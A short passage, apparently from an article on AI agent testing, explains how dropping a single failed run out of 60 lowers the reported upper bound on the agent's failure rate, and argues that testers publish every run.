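These calculations depend on every run being reported. One failure in 60 runs, rather than none, raises the highest failure rate that the testers can't rule out from 4.9% to about 7.7%. A team that drops a single failed run because the network was slow or the request was oddly phrased makes its agent look more than a third safer. Slow networks and odd requests are a normal part of clerical work, so the testers should publish those runs too and let readers decide which ones to excuse.
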